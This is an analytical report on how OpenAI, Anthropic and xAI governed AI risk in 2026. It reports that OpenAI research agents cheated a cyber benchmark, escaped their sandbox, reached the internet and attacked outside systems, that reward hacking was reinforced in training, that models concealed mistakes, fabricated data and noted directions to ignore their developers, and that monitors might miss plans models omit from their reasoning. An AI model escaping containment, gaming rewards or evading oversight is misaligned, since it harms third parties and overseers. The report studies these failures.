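A compliance officer might have had less to enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in place before the intrusion, covered released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. A research model being tested was at best a borderline case under these rules.

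Deadlines explain the missing monitoring better than the restart. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, and its technical report doesn't link the 7 July decision to a launch. Haste could still have influenced that decision indirectly, because staff who have heard that tests must move quickly may hesitate to delay one.

Weak security engineering clearly contributed. Many of the agents shared one login to the package store, and the sandbox depended heavily on that store being secure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. According to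 凤凰网, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a research laboratory that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own systems.

A second barrier would have helped even against unknown flaws like those in the package store, which OpenAI can fairly say it could not have patched. Asking what happens if a single barrier fails is routine risk management in other industries, so this explanation overlaps with the one about weak internal functions.

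The way OpenAI trained the models explains why they looked for a way out. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, as it did with flattery in GPT-4o. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common.

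The test then gave the agents plenty of reason to cheat. Across many attempts, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each share of the discussion by the number of tasks behind it gives

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47,

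so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A person checking the test beforehand for impossible tasks would have removed much of the pressure, although nobody can easily tell an impossible task from one that is merely very hard.

Immature science does not fully explain the training problem, because OpenAI already had a usable tool for detecting it. The models wrote quite openly about their cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had systems for reading that reasoning, but had used them mainly on its internal coding agents and not where the trouble started. It later searched the old records with the benefit of hindsight, and a search in May would have found less.

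These causes mostly reinforced one another. The agents looked for a way out because of their training, and they found one partly because of poor engineering, but neither cause explains why the tests were running again on 7 July.

### What OpenAI changed

According to the August report, OpenAI is writing a list of warning signs, called severity triggers, with a fixed response to each, so that staff know in advance which behaviour they must escalate. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A team that saw something like the May message board would no longer have to decide for itself whether to report it.

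OpenAI also said it would spell out who has the right, in such incidents, to pause or end an activity, isolate a system, arrange for affected companies to be told, and approve a restart. It promised to specify more precisely which safety, security and other teams must take part. The August report does not say who will hold each right.

The most concrete change is to alerts. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

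The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, staff kept a test running unless they saw a reason to stop it, but under the new rule they need a reason to continue. A simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Pausing is worthwhile when

chance of a real danger × damage if nobody stops it > cost of a pause.

If a pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and a break-in would cost $10 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real danger exceeds 0.2%. These figures are invented, but few responders could justify an estimate that low half an hour after a severe alert.

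Applied to the events of 2026, the new rules would have asked for something different at each stage.

| Date | What happened | What the new rules would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents reach the internet | Escalation under a severity trigger |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised letting the run continue | A pause, because the alarm was real |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Approval from someone with the right to give it |
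| 19 July | Staff began stopping the test after five and a half hours | A pause after about 30 minutes |

This assumes that OpenAI would have rated the June and July alerts as severe. Those alerts came from network security tools, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with its newer monitors. The rule also has drawbacks. SmarterX, a secondary source, estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. If false alarms are frequent, tired staff could also learn to dismiss pages quickly.

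OpenAI has paused training as well as tests. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the intrusion and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to SmarterX, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not stopped development as a whole.

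A second pause followed when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

During that pause OpenAI argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that companies should require structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to continue. It would cover the technical safeguards, how staff operate them and the investigation of past incidents. Requiring that investigation would have been valuable in July, because a team could not have argued for a restart without explaining the message board.

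OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power. A weak safety case may still be useful because someone has to write down their assumptions. It becomes a formality if the only people who judge the argument are those who want the run to continue.

By November the company had arranged its safeguards around three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, so launch is no longer the only step that requires approval. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the changes, says that training now happens offline and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds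 of giving the order, whereas on 19 July they took hours to begin doing so.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess how the models had behaved, and said that the two groups would publish their own report. Assessors who work inside a company can examine records that it would never publish, and its managers don't decide their promotions. But the company controls their access, and in this case they arrived after the incident and had no power to stop a run. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

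In September OpenAI added a procedure for disclosing incidents to the public. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a suspected incident for review. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases can take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled by colleagues can take the matter to senior leadership. This would help someone whose manager was withholding a report. It would have done little for the two employees who wrote the emails, because senior leadership had already turned them down.

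### The Preparedness team

While OpenAI was writing these rules, the Financial Times reported that the company had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed safeguards against them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) dates the reported closure to the end of July, just after the intrusion came to light. OpenAI denies closing the team. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version of the story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on 18 August.

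The two accounts differ less on where the work went. OpenAI says separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and that all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Whether the team closed is therefore unclear, but it lost its dedicated head, and specialists in each subject are now responsible for much of its work.

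TNW gives a reasonable argument for this arrangement. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better. But responsibility may be unclear when a problem spans several specialties. The message board involved hacking skill, cooperation between agents and a fault in training, so under the new structure several people might have been responsible for it, or nobody. Jain could combine the leaders' findings, provided that each leader passes them on.

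Independence is also a concern. TNW reports that OpenAI moved safety work back into its research organisation in July. In the three lines model, this brings the people who check a risk closer to the people who create it. The company was losing experienced staff at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams among the departures. The reported closure came too late to have caused the intrusion, but new escalation rules need experienced people to receive the warnings.

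### Whether better procedures miss the real problem

A sceptic could accept all of these reforms and still think that if a company needs staff on call around the clock to keep its models from attacking other businesses, its main problem is the models. Better escalation would catch more misbehaviour, but it wouldn't make the models less likely to misbehave.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Fried and Sabin report six further incidents, which began in October 2025, well before the intrusion. In one, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. Chen told them that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Alignment here means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Google, Meta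 and Anthropic have disclosed escapes of their own, so the way OpenAI is organised can't be the only cause. In September, after the first reforms, another OpenAI model reached the internet.

OpenAI's plans go beyond procedure. OpenAI says it will add alignment material earlier in training, reward models for honesty about what they have done, and set thresholds at which misbehaviour during a run leads to immediate containment or to changes before the next run. It also found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. In a hypothetical case where the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a company that carried out 10,000 runs should still expect about ten attacks, so it would still need someone to respond to alarms.

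The events of July also show how much procedure can change the damage a misaligned model does. Nobody retrained the research model between 7 July, when the tests restarted, and 20 July, when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely. It still had the same tendency to cheat, but it could no longer use that test to attack anyone. In June, on-call staff had looked at agents moving through the network and advised that the run could continue. In September, when a model got limited access to the internet, the company stopped its most important training for eleven days.

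The sceptic has a stronger case about the future. OpenAI's monitors work largely because its models still write down what they are planning. In the runs behind the intrusion, the models did so even when they were trying to deceive the automated graders. If later models learned to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, staff would receive fewer alerts and have much less evidence for judging whether an alert was real.

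## Anthropic: a safety policy run as an internal rulebook

OpenAI wrote many of its escalation rules only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a written rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. This voluntary framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. It works much like a compliance system, with a responsible officer, required approvals, a procedure for reporting breaches and a public log of changes. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

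### Who approves a decision, and who hears about it afterwards

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Specialists on its staff draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. They then send the decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

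The board therefore normally learns of a decision after the executives have made it. However, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic believes that AI across the industry poses a high risk and relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much the same danger anyway. This is sensible, because an executive who wants to keep up with competitors will find that argument especially attractive. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties.

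The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of breaches and proposes changes to the rules. This is a lot of power for a compliance role, and the officer can refuse approval. But Campos and colleagues would separate advising on a risk from deciding whether to take it, and under this policy the officer may later have to judge a complaint about a release they approved. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no protection for the officer against dismissal.

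Suppose an employee notices that a filter against questions about biological weapons isn't running. The employee can raise this, anonymously if they prefer, with the officer or with an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, the employee must also have the option of taking it to a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unfounded reports, and it must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public.

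Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches. Its contracts must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists, which rules out the terms that kept former OpenAI employees quiet. In March 2026, it published an updated reporting procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might break the policy (Anthropic, 2026). That could help an employee who isn't sure whether something odd they have seen deserves a formal complaint.

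Outsiders have a smaller role. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers can publish their criticism, but they normally receive the report after the executives have approved it.

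Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company moving at double speed would need an 81-fold increase in a single year.

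On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second a single model. But the company has to obtain an outside review only once a *model* has crossed the threshold. An officer who read this rule strictly could conclude that no review was required yet, although Anthropic had announced the development that the threshold was meant to catch.

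### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and listed four ways in which it had fallen short.

| Lapse | Cause given | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished tests three days after a three-month deadline | They were improving the tests | Anthropic extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending it | Ambiguous wording | Anthropic clarified the policy |
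| Some tests lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability | None | Anthropic began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one subject were not designed to show that a model had the required safety margin | No technique could measure the margin confidently | Anthropic changed the policy |

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. In three of the four, it corrected the problem by changing the rule. That isn't necessarily evasive, since nobody could have followed a rule that required an impossible measurement. The missing test methods are more worrying. They included basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, and testing without them can make a dangerous model look safe.

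Anthropic disclosed a much larger lapse in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million contractor exchanges with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy commits Anthropic to keeping such filters and controlling which trusted users are exempt.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the harm, because most may have had nothing to do with weapons. Catching the problem required no advance in AI safety research. A program could have compared the number of exchanges each day with the number the filters had checked, and alerted someone when the two differed. If an employee had deliberately exempted the contractors, recording the exemption with a name and an expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider it. The lapse is the best evidence from Anthropic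 that ordinary risk management could have changed an outcome. An annual outside review would have been a poor substitute for these controls, because an eleven-month lapse can begin and end between two reviews.

### Whether Anthropic is marking its own work

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of the company's reports but changed his mind because the August edition contained alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would admit to all of them. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. The Next Web adds that Anthropic gave itself a worse safety verdict in August than in February, which a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to do.

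Still, Anthropic sets many of its own tests. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The comparison with outsiders makes the claim more specific, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. The August *Risk Report* (2026) even includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks Claude poses.

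A second, independent search for lapses would give outsiders some idea of how many Anthropic misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic lists ten lapses in a year. A reviewer who hasn't seen the list finds eight, of which four are on it. The reviewer has found 40% of the lapses that Anthropic knew about. If the reviewer was equally likely to find the others, eight is also about 40% of the total, so the total is

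10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

The two lists together contain fourteen lapses, which leaves about six that nobody has found. The true number would be higher if some lapses are hard for anyone to find. The annual outside review could supply the second list, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results.

At most, the disclosures show that Anthropic finds some serious failures and is willing to publish them. They can't show that it finds most of its serious failures, and Anthropic took far too long to correct the contractor problem.

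### Tests that reached real systems

By early August 2026, Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had reached real systems during testing. A December 2026 Reuters story, based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes agents at Anthropic and OpenAI that escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. So neither company contained its agents or stopped them in time.

In the August report, Anthropic lists sandboxes and offline monitoring as controls on training and tests. Offline monitoring examines records afterwards, so it can reveal an escape but can't prevent one. A company that relies on these two controls has only the sandbox to stop an agent. OpenAI had the same weakness. For models that its staff use, Anthropic lists classifiers that block dangerous actions. If the tests had no such classifiers, adding them would have provided a second barrier.

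The Responsible Scaling Policy may also have helped little because it is about catastrophes, and a break-in at an ordinary business usually isn't one. The formal reporting procedure covers breaches of the policy, and an engineer who saw an agent leave its sandbox could reasonably have wondered whether that counted. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticizes the policy more broadly for having concentrated, since its first version, too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that today's AI can do. Anthropic says in the policy that it deals with other dangers elsewhere, for example in its usage rules. That answer is weaker for an escape during testing, because usage rules are mainly for customers.

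As part of its response to automated research, Anthropic plans to gather logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would deal with the problem more directly. If the system had already existed, staff would not have had to decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

Calling these agents "rogue" can obscure who was responsible. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that such language is risky, citing the Anthropic case as an example, according to Fortune (2026). People built the sandbox, decided what the agents could access and chose how closely to watch them, so an investigation should begin with those decisions.

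### Rewriting a rule before it applies

Anthropic now says that in its earlier policy it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not its rivals did the same. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

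The revised policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals in building a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that its safeguards will prevent a catastrophe. When several companies are close together in development and some are careless, Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

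Anthropic's main reason was that it feared less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped alone. Anthropic adds that careful developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argues that making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start.

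Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The timing strengthens this objection, because Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause. A promise to pause is useful only when a company would rather continue, and that is also when its leaders have the strongest reason to change the promise.

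Defenders can answer that fixed rules sometimes have bad effects. Anthropic dropped its three-month testing interval after finding that it encouraged staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Keeping to the interval would have meant stricter compliance but might have made the company less safe. The old policy was also less rigid than Semafor's phrase "binary trigger" suggests. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company couldn't introduce required safeguards immediately, it could use other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

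This defence works better for the testing interval than for the promise to pause. Anthropic changed the interval because it had learned something about testing, but it changed the promise mainly because of what rivals might do, which was foreseeable in 2023.

Two later events count in Anthropic's favour. In July 2026 it clarified the threshold for automated research so that AI which only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count. Anthropic could have used this narrower definition to put off crossing the threshold, but four months later it announced that it had met it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the danger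 depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic was willing, but much weaker evidence that the policy would have constrained leaders who were not.

A waiting period could protect against opportunistic changes while still allowing Anthropic to correct mistakes. At present the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. It could instead make stricter rules effective at once and delay looser ones by six months unless the trust agreed to an exception. This would probably not have preserved the old promise, since the people in charge had decided to drop it, but it would have given staff and outsiders time to object.

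### Who can overrule the executives

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic described its unusual structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which informs investors about the company and its risks. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The filing describes how votes are divided among several groups.

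| Group | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | Has no vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven founders' company | Holds 50.1% of the general vote | Can't elect the trust's directors |
| Other employees | Vote on certain limited matters | Have no general vote through these special shares |
| Ordinary shareholders | Share the rest of the general vote | Can't outvote the founders |

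The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. According to Stokel-Walker, they can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three. If those three opposed stopping a model, all four directors appointed by the trust would have to agree to stop it. The trust could replace a director who refused, but that takes time, and a release may be days away.

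Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses this by having the chief executive and the officer decide in most cases. Frazier also called the reliance on a few trustees, whom the founders initially helped choose, "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

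Another limit on the trust's power is that the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees helped reverse the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would also have votes. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks competent for general corporate governance but not built for AI safety. Its members may therefore depend heavily on the company's own experts to tell them when a model is dangerous.

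Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is also the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic's policy would bar someone with such a family tie from serving as an outside reviewer of a Risk Report. Because the founders hold more than half the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which require it to have an independent audit committee but not a majority of independent directors. Unlike the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq doesn't require internal auditors, so listing there doesn't by itself give the audit committee its own source of information inside the company.

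### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages (28%) to risks, while SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company also warns that as AI does more of its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

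Some of the difficulty is scientific. Anthropic told investors that it struggles to assess its models because they behave unexpectedly and can be aware that they are being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A compliance officer can confirm that staff ran a test but not that the model behaved naturally during it. The company also said that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz reads its central business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic's commercial success may therefore depend on the same automation that its policy treats as a reason for much stronger safeguards.

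The company's legal position is uncertain too. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) explains that customers and users could sue over what autonomous agents do. These agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days. If an agent deleted a third company's records, the customer might blame the model, and Anthropic might blame the customer's instructions. The third company would never have agreed to a contract limiting what it can claim. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists liability, contract protections and responsibility for agents' actions among the matters Anthropic considers unsettled.

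Lawyers write long lists of risks partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later say they weren't warned. The 93 pages are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic manages these risks well, but they make it hard for its executives to claim they didn't know about the risks. Selling shares also gives Anthropic's lawyers a new reason to check what the company says about safety, since investors can sue over misleading statements. That could make the Risk Reports more accurate, or it could lead cautious lawyers to remove the candid admissions that have made the reports useful.

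## xAI: changes to a live chatbot without effective review

Anthropic's rules deal mainly with building and releasing new models, but a company can also change a released chatbot's behavior within minutes by editing its instructions. At Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changes to the chatbot Grok caused serious problems three times in 2025. Grok answers posts on Musk's social network X, so the results were public.

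### Why a short edit needs a second reader

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Training a new model can take months, but an employee can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and the new version can reach every user at once. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists system prompts as a safeguard, alongside safety training and filters, so a careless edit can weaken that safeguard without any change to the model.

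Under change control for a chatbot, an employee might propose new wording for the chatbot's instructions and give a reason, and a colleague would have to read and approve it. Software would then put the same questions to the chatbot under the old and new instructions, and someone would examine the differences. The company would try the new version on a small share of users, log the change and keep the old version ready in case it has to revert.

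Reading and testing catch different faults. If an edit spoils a share *p* of answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test questions reveal it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To use invented figures, a hundred test questions would have a 99.4% chance of exposing an edit that spoils one answer in twenty, but only about a 1% chance of exposing one that spoils one answer in ten thousand. However, an edit with such a narrow effect usually concerns a single subject, and a colleague could notice it just by reading the edited sentence.

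### February, May and July 2025

In February 2025, X users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

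So xAI had some form of review, but it let through an edit that nobody else had agreed to. Babuschkin's remark about culture is a weak excuse, because a second reader should catch a new employee's misunderstanding, and this one took no technical skill to spot.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and continued for several hours (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which it said broke its internal policies. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The company promised safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review, and it began publishing the system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change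 (IT-Online).

Three months after the first incident, someone could still change what Grok told the public without getting permission. This is the best evidence in the xAI case that weak internal practice caused a failure. A technical lock requiring a second employee's approval would probably have prevented the change, and software companies have used such locks for years. Grok also questioned the accepted number of Holocaust deaths that week, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. A good log of changes would have helped determine this.

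At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that feeds instructions to Grok. By its account, the update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

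If that account is right, the safeguard promised in May would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the prompt. A colleague reading the published version might have seen nothing wrong. Testing the whole chatbot or releasing the change gradually would have been more likely to help. If only 1% of users had received the change, sixteen hours of use would have caused about as much exposure as less than ten minutes of use by everyone.

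However, xAI had also loosened Grok's instructions on purpose. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek (2025)) reports that over the holiday weekend before the outburst, xAI added a published instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 9 July Musk said Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that the underlying model contained "too much garbage" (Maginative (2025)). Outsiders can't tell how much each of these causes contributed. Musk's post does show that the owner was working on the prompt himself, and an employee asked to approve the owner's edit is in a weak position to refuse.

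Review can also delay repairs, since editing the prompt is often the fastest fix. Later in July, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said when asked for its opinion. xAI adjusted the prompts and published the details, according to Willison (2025). A sensible rule would let staff restore an earlier version at once, with review afterwards, but require approval before they add new wording.

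### The sexualised images of early 2026

The controls xAI promised in May 2025 concerned edits to Grok's instructions, but the next scandal came from a product feature. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it undressed them. Salvaggio (2026) cites an analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour, or roughly 160,000 for each day the company delayed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on X.

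xAI first replied that "legacy media lies". X's safety team then warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. The published instructions did help outsiders check what the company was doing: reporters could see that Grok's safety guidelines on GitHub had not changed for two months, as *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported. But publication only lets people see a bad instruction. Someone at the company still has to change it.

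Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Late on 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The restrictions only partly worked. Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues, and Grok still made sexualised images when they asked in private, even after they told it that the person had not consented (Gairola, 2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

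The private tests expose a weakness in how xAI looks for problems. xAI argues in its framework that putting Grok on X lets it watch public conversations and respond quickly. The public gave xAI plenty of evidence in February, May and July 2025, but only after Grok had misbehaved. X users also can't report what happens in a stranger's private conversation, a limit xAI acknowledges in the framework.

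SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Part of change control is therefore a legal duty for social networks under British law. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not reached a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

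The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service each year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough connected that the company had to include it. Even if the law did not require it, a competent risk manager would have assessed an image generator attached to a huge social network.

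### When the owner wants the behaviour

X's safety team had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to ForkLog's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Grok's own safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

The same investigation traces the problem to Musk, who allegedly pushed for more sexual content to make Grok popular (The Independent). The company judged Grok partly by how many seconds people spent using it. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* describes a waiver in which staff agreed to work with sexual and disturbing material. A source told KEYT that Musk was "really unhappy" at a meeting about restrictions on the image generator. Around that time, three safety employees, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, announced they were leaving.

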